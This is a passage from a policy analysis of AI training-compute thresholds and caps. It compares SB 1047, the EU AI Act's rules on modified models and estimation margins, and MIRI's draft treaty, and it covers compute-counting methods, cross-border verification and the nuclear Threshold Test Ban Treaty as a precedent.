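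For the smallest models SB 1047 would have covered, which took just over 10^26 operations, its fixed threshold is close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the EU's rule would let a modifier add more than 3 × 10^26 before becoming a provider, while SB 1047's threshold would still have been 3 × 10^25.

Legislators called a copy fine-tuned with compute below the threshold a "covered model derivative", and required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm. The EU puts no comparable duty on the original provider for a third party's changes. But the bill left a gap, probably by accident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version, gives only the compute threshold in the definitions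 of covered model and derivative. Legislators later added the $10 million condition to both. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $7 million was then neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless it had also been combined with other software.

### One model and four more rounds of training

Suppose a South Korean company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. A Canadian organisation trains it further with 4 × 10^23 and publishes the result. Organisations in Brazil, India and Japan then do the same in turn, each starting from the latest version. The model's running total is:

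| Organisation | Own compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Canadian | 4 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Brazilian | 4 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Indian | 4 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Japanese | 4 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

If all five models are on the EU market, the South Korean company is a provider of a general-purpose model. Each of the other four organisations used 4 × 10^23, below its threshold of 10^24 or slightly more, so none becomes a provider. Together they have added 1.6 × 10^24, more than half of the original compute. A single organisation that added this much in one modification would be a provider, but the Commission has no rule for adding up successive modifications by different organisations.

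The result reverses if the South Korean company never disclosed its compute and the others cannot estimate it, because the threshold then drops to 3.3 × 10^22 and all four become providers. They would have to document their changes, though none of them could calculate the model's total compute.

Under SB 1047 nobody would have had to count anything, because the original model is far below 10^26 operations. If every figure in the example were fifty times larger, the original would be a covered model, but each later step would take 2 × 10^25 operations, still below the fine-tuning threshold. None of the four would be a developer under the bill, although together they would have added 8 × 10^25. The bill did cover groups "acting in concert", as the New York and Illinois laws do, which would matter if the four had planned the work together. SB 53 counts a developer's "material modifications"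 towards the total, but the example with its original figures would still be at less than a twentieth of that law's threshold.

Now suppose a treaty forbids training above 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a figure at which the choice of unit decides the outcome:

| Unit of the cap | What each organisation counts | Who breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Its own run | Nobody |
| Developer | All its own compute | Nobody |
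| Model over its life, whoever trains it | Its own run plus the total it inherited | The Indian organisation, then the Japanese one |
| Family | Every run on the base or on any version of it | The same two |

The Indian organisation breaches the cap by 5%, though it used no more compute than the Canadian or Brazilian one and simply came third.

The last two units give different answers if the four organisations work separately, each starting from the South Korean original. No model then exceeds 3.4 × 10^24, so none breaches a limit on the compute used over a model's life. The family still reaches 4.6 × 10^24, and the third organisation to train would breach a family limit because of work that had no effect on its own model. People make many versions of a popular open model, so a family limit would soon forbid all further training on it.

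Under MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 per run, all four later runs would be illegal. Each would be at four times the limit, and each would be in a different state.

### Which state has to act

The European Commission can enforce the AI Act against a provider established anywhere, and it does not need to know where the chips used for training were located. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU.

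Contracts can also move the role of provider from one organisation to another. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the market for its model, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. These rules are sensible for deciding whom to fine, but a treaty binds states, and governments could use similar contracts to have a breach counted against another state. A model that a laboratory trains and keeps for research has no provider.

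The Cursor case involves at least two states, since Moonshot is in Beijing and Cursor is in San Francisco. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through a training platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the later Composer 2.5 has 32 billion parameters active for each token. If Moonshot had trained the base on 15 trillion tokens, a number assumed only for the arithmetic, the base would have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Composer 2, at four times that, would total 1.15 × 10^25, of which Cursor's share is 8.6 × 10^24. Under a cap of 10^25, China and the United States could each point out that its own company stayed below the limit, even though the model would be over it.

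A treaty could assign responsibility based on where the chips are, the home state of the company that orders the run, or who controls the weights. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor when deciding who has modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model over the internet on the model owner's computers. These tests can make different states responsible. For example, the Indian organisation might rent chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company.

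The location of the chips is probably the best first test of which state is responsible, because officials there can enter the building and stop the run. The company's home state should be responsible too, or companies would train in the least careful country. Each state would also need a clear duty, such as refusing any run that would take a model's total training compute over the cap. India could then be at fault for allowing the third round, whatever Canada and Brazil had allowed before.

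### The unit a cap could use

The one-third rule does not suit a fixed cap, because it lets a modifier add more compute to a larger model. For Llama 3.1 405B the allowance is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The allowance may also grow with each modification, because the guidelines do not specify whether "the original model" means the version a modifier starts from or the first release. If four organisations in turn each added just under a third to a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would reach about 9.5 × 10^24 under the first reading and 7 × 10^24 under the second.

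SB 1047's fixed figure is closer to what a cap needs because the allowance stays the same however large the model is. But it applies to each round of fine-tuning separately, so a series of smaller rounds can add up to any amount.

The EU's life-cycle rule is the most useful of the three if negotiators remove the condition that the same provider does the work. The compute total would then carry over when the weights pass from one organisation to another, and a shared base model would be counted once. Negotiators would rarely need to decide whether a modified model is new. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways to decide this for the EU, either by comparing what a model can do before and after a change or by using indirect signs such as compute. Before training, a regulator would have only the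 indirect signs.

If compute is counted over a model's whole life, the parties would have to agree whether a developer who reuses only part of a network, such as the part that processes images, inherits the old model's whole total. Each organisation would also need to know the total it was inheriting. Cursor did not at first disclose that it had used Kimi, so developers who trained a model like Composer 2 further could have started from the wrong total.

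A treaty could handle missing records as the EU's fallback does, by substituting a legal figure for the unknown one. It would have to use a harsher figure, though, and treat an undocumented model as already at the cap, so that nobody could legally train it further. That would give developers a strong reason to publish their totals, but it would also bar further training of many older public models whose makers never recorded a total.

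## How accurate is the count, and can another state check it?

The total that a developer reports, or passes on with a model's weights, is an estimate. According to Erben and colleagues, no method gives the exact number of operations, because driver software, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect what the hardware does. The European Commission lets providers choose any method and describes two, one based on the chips and the other on the model's architecture.

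### Counting from the chips and counting from the model

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they run, in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. If a cluster mixes types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

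In one of its examples, the Commission takes an image model whose developer had published a figure of 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, that gives

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

which the Commission rounds to 10^23. The chip-hours came from the developer, but the Commission assumed the 50%. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. If the same range holds for image models, this one took between 4.3 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 lies between the two.

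The architecture method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. For most language models this gives the 6PD formula, which is six operations per parameter (P) per token (D). A developer knows its parameters and tokens almost exactly, so the main source of error is the factor of six. If the developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest, each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six. Some image models reuse the same parameters across a whole picture, so their compute also depends on the picture's size. An inspector who applied the formula without asking about the model's design could get the wrong total.

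Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals little about a model's design. However, it cannot separate one kind of work from another, and when two programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure how much each one uses it. The Commission's counting rule requires developers to separate kinds of work, since it includes discarded synthetic samples but leaves out evaluations and failed experiments. A developer using only hardware figures would have to run the counted and uncounted work on different chips. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques from the count.

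### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to apply both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference is within one standard deviation of the average.

They propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. When the estimates differ by the average amount, the geometric mean is about 18% from either one. In the sample guidance annexed to their study, though, they use the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. The choice could decide whether a training run is legal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If a developer's estimates are 8.5 × 10^23 and 1.19 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^24, which is over the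 cap, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^23, which is under it.

Their 20% allowance comes from that gap and covers minor techniques, not errors in the total. A treaty that copied both the allowance and the EU's 30% margin would let a developer combine them.

Dual reporting is also supposed to expose false figures, but how well it works depends on how U is obtained. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by dividing the tokens they process per second by the most the chips could process for that model. This calculation already uses the parameters and the tokens, so the hardware method gives the same result as 6PD. If a developer understated its tokens, its reported U would also fall, and the two estimates would still match. An independent check would need a U measured on the chips themselves. Regulators could also estimate chip-hours from electricity use, as Erben and colleagues suggest.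 The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

Even with independent figures, honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, which makes fraud hard to prove. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Under a cap of 10^24, a developer could report 9 × 10^23 while its chip records implied 8 × 10^24, and the gap would still be below that threshold.

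### What a 30% margin does to a cap

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows for the difficulty of being precise, for example before training has finished, and expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A treaty that paired this margin with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would produce the following results:

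| Reported (FLOP) | True total could be | Within a cap of 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^23 | 5.3 × 10^23 to 9.9 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 8 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^23 to 1.04 × 10^24 | Uncertain |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^23 to 1.56 × 10^24 | Uncertain |
| 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^24 to 1.95 × 10^24 | No |

A party that wanted to be sure of complying would have to report at most about 7.7 × 10^23, which is 10^24 divided by 1.3. A party willing to exploit the uncertainty could report up to about 1.43 × 10^24, nearly twice as much, and still argue that the true total might be lawful.

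The words "of the reported estimate" matter too. If negotiators wrote "30% of the true total" instead, a reported 8 × 10^23 could mean a true total as high as 1.14 × 10^24, and the safe figure would fall to 7 × 10^23.

The margin is also narrower than the average gap between the two methods. If a developer reports the lower of two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, and the higher one is right, the true total is 40% above the reported one, so the developer would have broken the Commission's standard just by picking the wrong method.

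For a single run on a known dataset, a 30% margin is more than a developer needs. The developer can count tokens as training proceeds, and for Llama 3.1 405B the simple formula came within about 6% of the detailed calculation. Compute is harder to count when it was used for private data from an outside supplier or for earlier training by someone else. A treaty could set a narrow margin for parameter updates and a wider one for everything else, but the parties would then have to report the two amounts separately.

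### Number formats

Computers store each number in a model using 32, 16 or 8 bits, and sometimes fewer. Shorter numbers are less precise, but each halving of the length typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Erben and colleagues describe 16 bits as the current industry standard, as far as developers have disclosed their formats, and 8 bits as promising.

The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the precision. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues take either the total number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit format, whichever is higher. They don't give a conversion rule, but their measure of chip capacity scales with the length of the numbers, which suggests that one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones. On that assumption, a run of 8 × 10^23 operations counts as follows:

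| Format | European Commission | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit | 8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |

A 32-bit training run of 8 × 10^23 operations is 20% below a cap of 10^24 by the Commission's count but 60% above it by MIRI's, which converts the run to 1.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations. An 8-bit run of the same size would convert to only 4 × 10^23, so MIRI's count uses the unconverted total of 8 × 10^23 instead. Miotti's 2023 treaty draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. If it scaled operations the same way, a 16-bit run of 8 × 10^23 operations would count as 4 × 10^23.

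The Commission's rule is a better guide to capability. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. MIRI's rule better matches what an inspector can observe, because the 32-bit run keeps the chips busy about twice as long. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours and the 16-bit speed would calculate roughly 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

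The same inspector would undercount the 8-bit run. It takes half as long as a 16-bit run of the same size, so the calculation would give 4 × 10^23 when the total under both rules is 8 × 10^23. Inspectors would have to see the training code to know the format, or assume the one with the fewest bits. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the format with the fewest bits when work in several formats shares a chip, and accept that this may overstate the total.

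Neither rule is clear about formats much shorter than 8 bits. BitNet, a research design, replaces most multiplications with operations on single bits. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six in the formula could then fall to about 0.16, which would let a developer train on about 38 times as many tokens under the same cap. However, they derive the 0.16 from energy use, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. The EU's threshold refers to floating-point operations, so a developer could also argue that single-bit operations don't count. That argument would be weaker under the American laws, which count integer operations too.

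### What an inspector could confirm from the chips

The model that passed under MIRI's draft in an earlier example took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to pre-train. Suppose its developer used 1,000 H100s for 30 days. At the 990 trillion FLOP per second that Scher and colleagues give for the chip, the chips could have done at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations. An inspector who confirmed the number and type of chips and the 30 days, but not the utilisation, would know only that the real figure was probably between 5.1 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24. The developer's figure implies a utilisation of 35%, which is plausible, but 45% is also plausible and would have put the model over the cap.

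If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records show the chips and hours used, along with networking and power draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now. But each cloud company's records cover only its own service, and a developer can split its work between several companies or use its own data centre. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU regulator would depend on other governments for the records. Under a treaty, each state would have the records for its own territory, and a foreign inspector would have to trust that state to hand over all of them.

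Power meters can show that a large group of chips ran for weeks. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. But climate simulations and other scientific computing can draw similar power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power data would lead to false alarms. Software that combines power data with network and memory signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the software on developers who disguise their work.

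The best solution would be a meter on the chip. H100s already contain counters that track FLOP, but these are accessed through the chips' firmware and were designed for debugging, not to resist a dishonest owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that proper meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The paper argues that a meter need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

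Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, with a record of the data used between them. Inspectors then rerun a few segments on computers that both sides trust and check that they get the same weights. This would confirm the parameters, the tokens and the number format together, but nobody has yet worked out protocols that are secure and efficient at this scale.

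Without such tools, an inspector could work out only the ceiling from chip numbers, running time and datasheets, with U set at 100%. Negotiators could apply the cap to this ceiling instead of to real operations. The 1,000 H100s would then reach 10^24 in just under 12 days, after only 3.5 × 10^23 real operations at 35% utilisation. This would end disputes about utilisation, but developers with slower software would get fewer real operations from the same allowance, and everyone would have a new reason to run chips more efficiently.

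### Facts that only the developer knows

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see the training code, data and chip records, but could not take any data away. The treaty's technical body could also ask for copies of the model during and after training. This access would let an inspector apply the 6PD formula to a declared run without relying on the developer's estimate of utilisation. Developers would resist, since they regard architecture and dataset size as trade secrets. Chips with protected areas that can verify a calculation without revealing it may eventually help, but current versions don't support work spread across many chips.

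The EU's wider total is much harder to check, because some of its parts leave little trace in either the model or its data:

| Fact | What an outsider could examine | How well it could establish the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The site, purchase records, cloud records | Well, at sites the inspector knows about |
| Running time | Power meters, billing records, logs | Well for a whole site, less well for one job |
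| Utilisation | Chip counters, repeated segments of training | Poorly today |
| Parameters and tokens | Model files, training data, code | Well, with full access |
| Discarded synthetic samples | Logs of the model that wrote them | Only if the developer kept complete logs |
| Purpose of an experiment | Staff interviews, internal documents | Poorly |
| Compute used by an outside supplier | The supplier's records | Only if the supplier or its government cooperates |

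In the MIRI example, another model used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to write part of the training text. If the developer had discarded nine tokens for every one it kept, writing that text would have taken 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which alone is twice the cap. Inspectors could not tell this from the finished dataset, and the developer could falsely report the chip time as work for customers.

The purpose of a computation is even harder to check, and the Commission's total depends on it when a developer describes discarded samples as a failed experiment. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only source outsiders have for such facts. They also suggest comparing a model's test results with its reported compute, since a model that performs unusually well for that amount may have had more training than its developer reported. It could just as well have had better data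 or a better method, so an unexpectedly high score would justify an inquiry but could hardly prove a breach.

Two states looking at the same files would agree more easily on a total that counts only the compute used for parameter updates, as the EU does for its lower threshold.

### The limit on nuclear tests

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for their numerical caps, and argue that numbers prevent disputes over qualitative wording. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1974. According to PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work for nuclear disarmament, each agreed to prohibit, prevent and not carry out underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT.

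Weapon designers could not predict a test's energy, or yield, exactly. According to a State Department record, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to make every effort to comply with the limit, but "one or two slight unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. A breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States also told the Soviet Union that it would review every such breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

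The governments made this allowance without raising the 150-kiloton limit. The EU's 30% margin, by contrast, applies to every estimate. On a limit of 150 kilotons, it would have allowed tests of up to 195 kilotons, as often as a party liked. The understanding instead limited how many breaches would be excused, though it did not define "slight".

The allowance would be more generous for a training run than it was for a nuclear test. A developer can watch its token count and stop a run before the limit, but nobody can stop a nuclear explosion before it passes 150 kilotons. Miscounts would come mainly from synthetic data, outside suppliers and inherited weights. A state also conducts its own nuclear tests, whereas hundreds of companies might train models on its territory and could compete for one or two permitted breaches a year.

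The US government did not seek ratification until 1976. According to the Ford Library Museum's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a government release from that year, the treaty would have been incomplete without a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Without one, a state could presumably have passed off a large weapon test as a peaceful explosion, since both shake the ground in the same way. A compute cap that exempts work done for certain purposes has the same weakness.

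From 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a critical paper from the Heritage Foundation, accused the Soviet Union of violations. The paper shows that compliance was disputed despite the numerical limit, but not that the Soviet Union had exceeded it. In June 1990 the two governments agreed new verification protocols to replace the original ones. According to FAS, the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed.

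The Arms Control Association lists three means of verification under the treaty: seismic monitoring, on-site inspections and hydrodynamic measurement, in which instruments near the explosion track its shock wave. Scientists in another country can estimate the yield of a large test from the strength of its seismic waves, although the estimate depends on the local rock. AI training has no good equivalent. A data centre's heat and power use may show from outside that its chips are working, but not how many operations belong to a particular model. A compute cap would therefore need inspectors on site from the start, whereas the nuclear powers could observe their limit for years with mostly remote measurements.

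MIRI's draft has no allowance for slight breaches. A state that discovers a run above the limit must report it to the technical body and halt it, and the run may resume only with that body's approval. This could serve the same purpose as the consultations of the 1970s if someone finds the excess during training. If they find it only after the run has finished, it is too late to halt the run, and the draft's article on training has no rule for the finished model.

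## How does a rebuttable presumption differ from a hard cap?

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can still argue that the model is not among the most capable. Crossing that threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning that officials treat the model as one of the most capable unless the developer shows otherwise. Under a hard cap, exceeding the limit is itself the breach, and evidence that the model is harmless makes no difference.

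### How the EU classifies a model

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers owe extra duties. A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Officials treat training compute as evidence of high-impact capabilities, and presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that it may add benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and other indicators through delegated acts, which are rules the Act empowers it to make. Until it does, the only things that oblige a provider to notify are the compute threshold and the one-third rule for companies that modify a model already in the class.

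Under Article 52, a provider may argue in its notification that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to supply the evidence. Before rejecting the arguments, officials must send the provider a draft decision, let it reply and give it access to the file.

Contesting the classification does not postpone a provider's duties. They apply from the day its model meets the condition, and if its arguments succeed, they end only when the Commission tells it so. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it turns out that the Commission relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

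### What counts as evidence

A provider's most direct argument against the presumption is that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission expects the provider to submit what it knows about the model's capabilities, such as benchmark results. If training is not finished, the provider can submit forecasts, such as extrapolations from smaller runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, and the tools it will use.

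The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a close case goes against the provider. The Commission considers how far training compute exceeds 10^25, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 would presumably find it easier to win than one at 9 × 10^25. It also compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to change as capabilities increase.

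A provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model poses no systemic risk. It cannot rely on safeguards to make this argument. If the provider has trained the model to refuse questions about weapons, for example, the Commission treats this as a way of managing the risk and still classifies the model as one with systemic risk.

Heim and Koessler point out that the results of capability tests change with the wording of the questions and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. They also think forecasts made before training are probably still highly unreliable. Companies can also choose convenient tests. The EU can tolerate these weaknesses because the Commission can reverse its decision if it wrongly accepts a rebuttal. If a treaty let developers rebut a cap before training, inspectors would have only the forecasts, and one mistake could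 produce the kind of model the parties wanted to prevent.

### Models below the figure

The Commission can also designate a model as part of the class when its compute is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Springlex's online copy of *Annex XIII* lists, among other criteria, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the number of users, and training compute, or in its place the estimated cost, time or energy of training.

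The duties then begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and if that fails it may ask again six months later. If a provider should have notified the Commission but did not, the Commission can still designate its model, but the duties date from when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

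As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation, and no provider appears to have publicly contested a classification. This is weak evidence about how the procedure works, because providers make their case in correspondence with the Commission, so a dispute could easily go unreported. The enforcement system is also new. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the scientific panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. One set concerned the safety and security of models, and the Commission has not named the companies that received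 it.

### Who has to prove what

Without a presumption, the Commission would have to show that a model was among the most capable before imposing any duties, and the provider would hold most of the evidence. The presumption instead requires the provider to show that its model is not among the most capable. A cap applies regardless of capability, so the parties can argue only about how much compute the training used.

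Errors in the count therefore do more damage under a cap. Suppose a developer reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP when the true total is 9 × 10^24. In the EU, it can either correct the figure or show that the model is ordinary. Under a cap of 10^25, only the correction would help. If the developer instead reports 9 × 10^24 and the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, the Commission can still designate the model if it proves very capable. Under a cap, the run would appear lawful unless someone recounted the compute.

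A simple calculation shows how strong the link between compute and danger has to be. Let p be the probability that a model above the line is dangerous, h the harm that the rule prevents if it is, and c the cost of applying the rule to a harmless model. On average the rule does more good than harm if

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (c + h).

If h is a thousand times c, a probability of about 0.1% is enough. If h is only ten times c, the probability must be above 9%. A ban burdens a harmless developer far more than a notice does, so c is higher, but a ban also prevents more harm. Scher and colleagues believe the harm could include human extinction, which makes h so large that they can justify a ban even if compute is a poor guide to danger. People who expect less harm, or who think evaluations would catch a dangerous model in time, will want much better evidence before they accept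 a ban.

### Two models that the figure misjudges

Suppose an Indonesian company plans a model for regional languages that will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It has little text in those languages and trains on it many times over, so the model will be far behind the leaders. A French company has better data and methods, so it needs only 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that equals the leaders. To compare the two regimes directly, suppose a treaty sets a cap at the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP.

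In the EU, the Indonesian company notifies the Commission before training and attaches forecasts from smaller versions. If the Commission accepts them, the company has to meet only the basic obligations for general-purpose models. If the Commission wrongly rejects them, the company must pay for evaluations and risk management that its model does not need, but it can still release the model. Under the cap, it would have to shorten the run by at least a sixth. Nobody would then train the full model or find out that it would have been harmless.

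The French company does not have to notify anyone in the EU. On a strict reading it owes the heavier duties anyway, since its model does have high-impact capabilities, but the Commission does not appear to have specified any test for such capabilities other than compute. In practice, officials or the scientific panel would probably notice the model's scores after release, and the Commission could then designate it. The model might be on sale for months before its provider had to assess the risks. Under the cap, the training would be legal. The parties could lower the figure afterwards, but that would affect only later runs.

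### Compute as a first filter

Because a compute threshold will misclassify some models, Heim and Koessler want it to serve only as a first filter. Precautions such as stronger security can start at the threshold, as long as the developer may drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler consider the EU's rebuttal procedure a good example.

Other fields use similar filters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, but the number of users does not establish that the platform is harmful. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and studies it further only if it does.

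Heim and Koessler would also count only pre-training compute, because re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be burdensome and would barely change the total. This does little harm when the threshold is only a filter, since evaluators would test the fine-tuned model anyway, but a cap that counted only pre-training would leave post-training compute unlimited.

Heim and Koessler allow compute alone to decide whether a requirement applies in some cases, if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies. Their example is a duty on large providers of computing power to check who their customers are. They also argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. MIRI's draft does the opposite by banning training at a tenth of the compute that triggers paperwork in the EU. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described thresholds between 10^24 and 10^25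 as very cautious and the most likely to burden harmless models, although they thought such thresholds could become justified if society adapted too slowly.

Scher and colleagues defend the low figure partly by arguing that setting it too high could let someone train a dangerous model. Governments would then have to control everyone who runs that model as well as everyone who trains models, which would require more invasive measures.

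### Exemptions and presumptions in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues propose a cap with exceptions. The treaty's technical body could authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for anything else that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out could permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's supervision. The United States or China could veto a carve-out as members of the Executive Council.

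A carve-out depends on the kind of activity, whereas an EU rebuttal depends on what a particular model can do. Proving that its model would be weak would not help the Indonesian company unless the Director-General approved that kind of project. A hospital might get an exemption for a medical model without forecasting its abilities, and the technical body would then have to make sure that the model was not also a strong general one. The EU deals with specialised models more simply. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that only plays chess or predicts the weather, for example, is not general-purpose however much compute it takes, so it needs no exemption.

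A carve-out may create a "presumption of approval" for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which normally need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues do not explain what evidence would rebut the presumption, or whether it binds the inspectors as well as the technical body. If it binds only the technical body, a single inspector could still block the run.

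Under the draft's harshest presumption, which is in its definitions, the parties must assume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation aims to create artificial superintelligence. The draft has a general procedure for disputes but no specific way to rebut this presumption.

The assumption matters because the draft permits "protective actions", including cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes, against anyone trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. A state must have credible evidence and act proportionately, and except in urgent cases it must first try other measures, such as sanctions. Suppose a company miscounts and finishes a run of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. A hostile government would not have to prove that the company wanted to build superintelligence, only that the run was unauthorised and over the limit. Proportionality ought to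 rule out a strike over a 5% excess, but the company's government could not use the company's innocent purpose as a defence.

The draft also gives officials some control over dangerous models below the cap. If monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause the run or a whole class of runs. It may also test finished models and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need revising. A worrying test result can therefore change the limit for everyone, whereas in the EU it can change the legal status of one model.

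The table applies each approach to the two companies. For MIRI's draft, take a tenth of each company's compute, to match the lower cap.

| Approach | Indonesian company (weak model, above the figure) | French company (strong model, below the figure) |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | May train; owes the heavier duties unless the Commission accepts its evidence | May train without notifying; the Commission can designate the model |
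| Cap alone | May not train | May train |
| MIRI's draft | May not train without a carve-out | Needs approval; the technical body can pause the run |

### Why a fixed figure drifts

A figure that works when legislators choose it will gradually stop working. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how many models would pass the EU's threshold. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would spend 40% of it on training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided this compute among models of different sizes in line with the pattern from 2017 to 2023. After 1,000 simulations they obtained these totals, with 90% intervals in brackets:

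| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When applied to 2020–2023, the method gave intervals that contained the real counts every time. This is only a weak test of the forecast for 10^25, because just four models had passed that figure by the end of 2023. The totals also don't measure how many models the EU regulates, because some developers never offer their models there and the underlying database leaves out less notable models.

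Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, six of them in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is above their median forecast but within their interval. Progress past 10^26 may have been slower. Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of such models in its article on the Illinois law, against a median forecast of 24 for the end of 2026. But many developers keep their totals secret, so both counts are uncertain.

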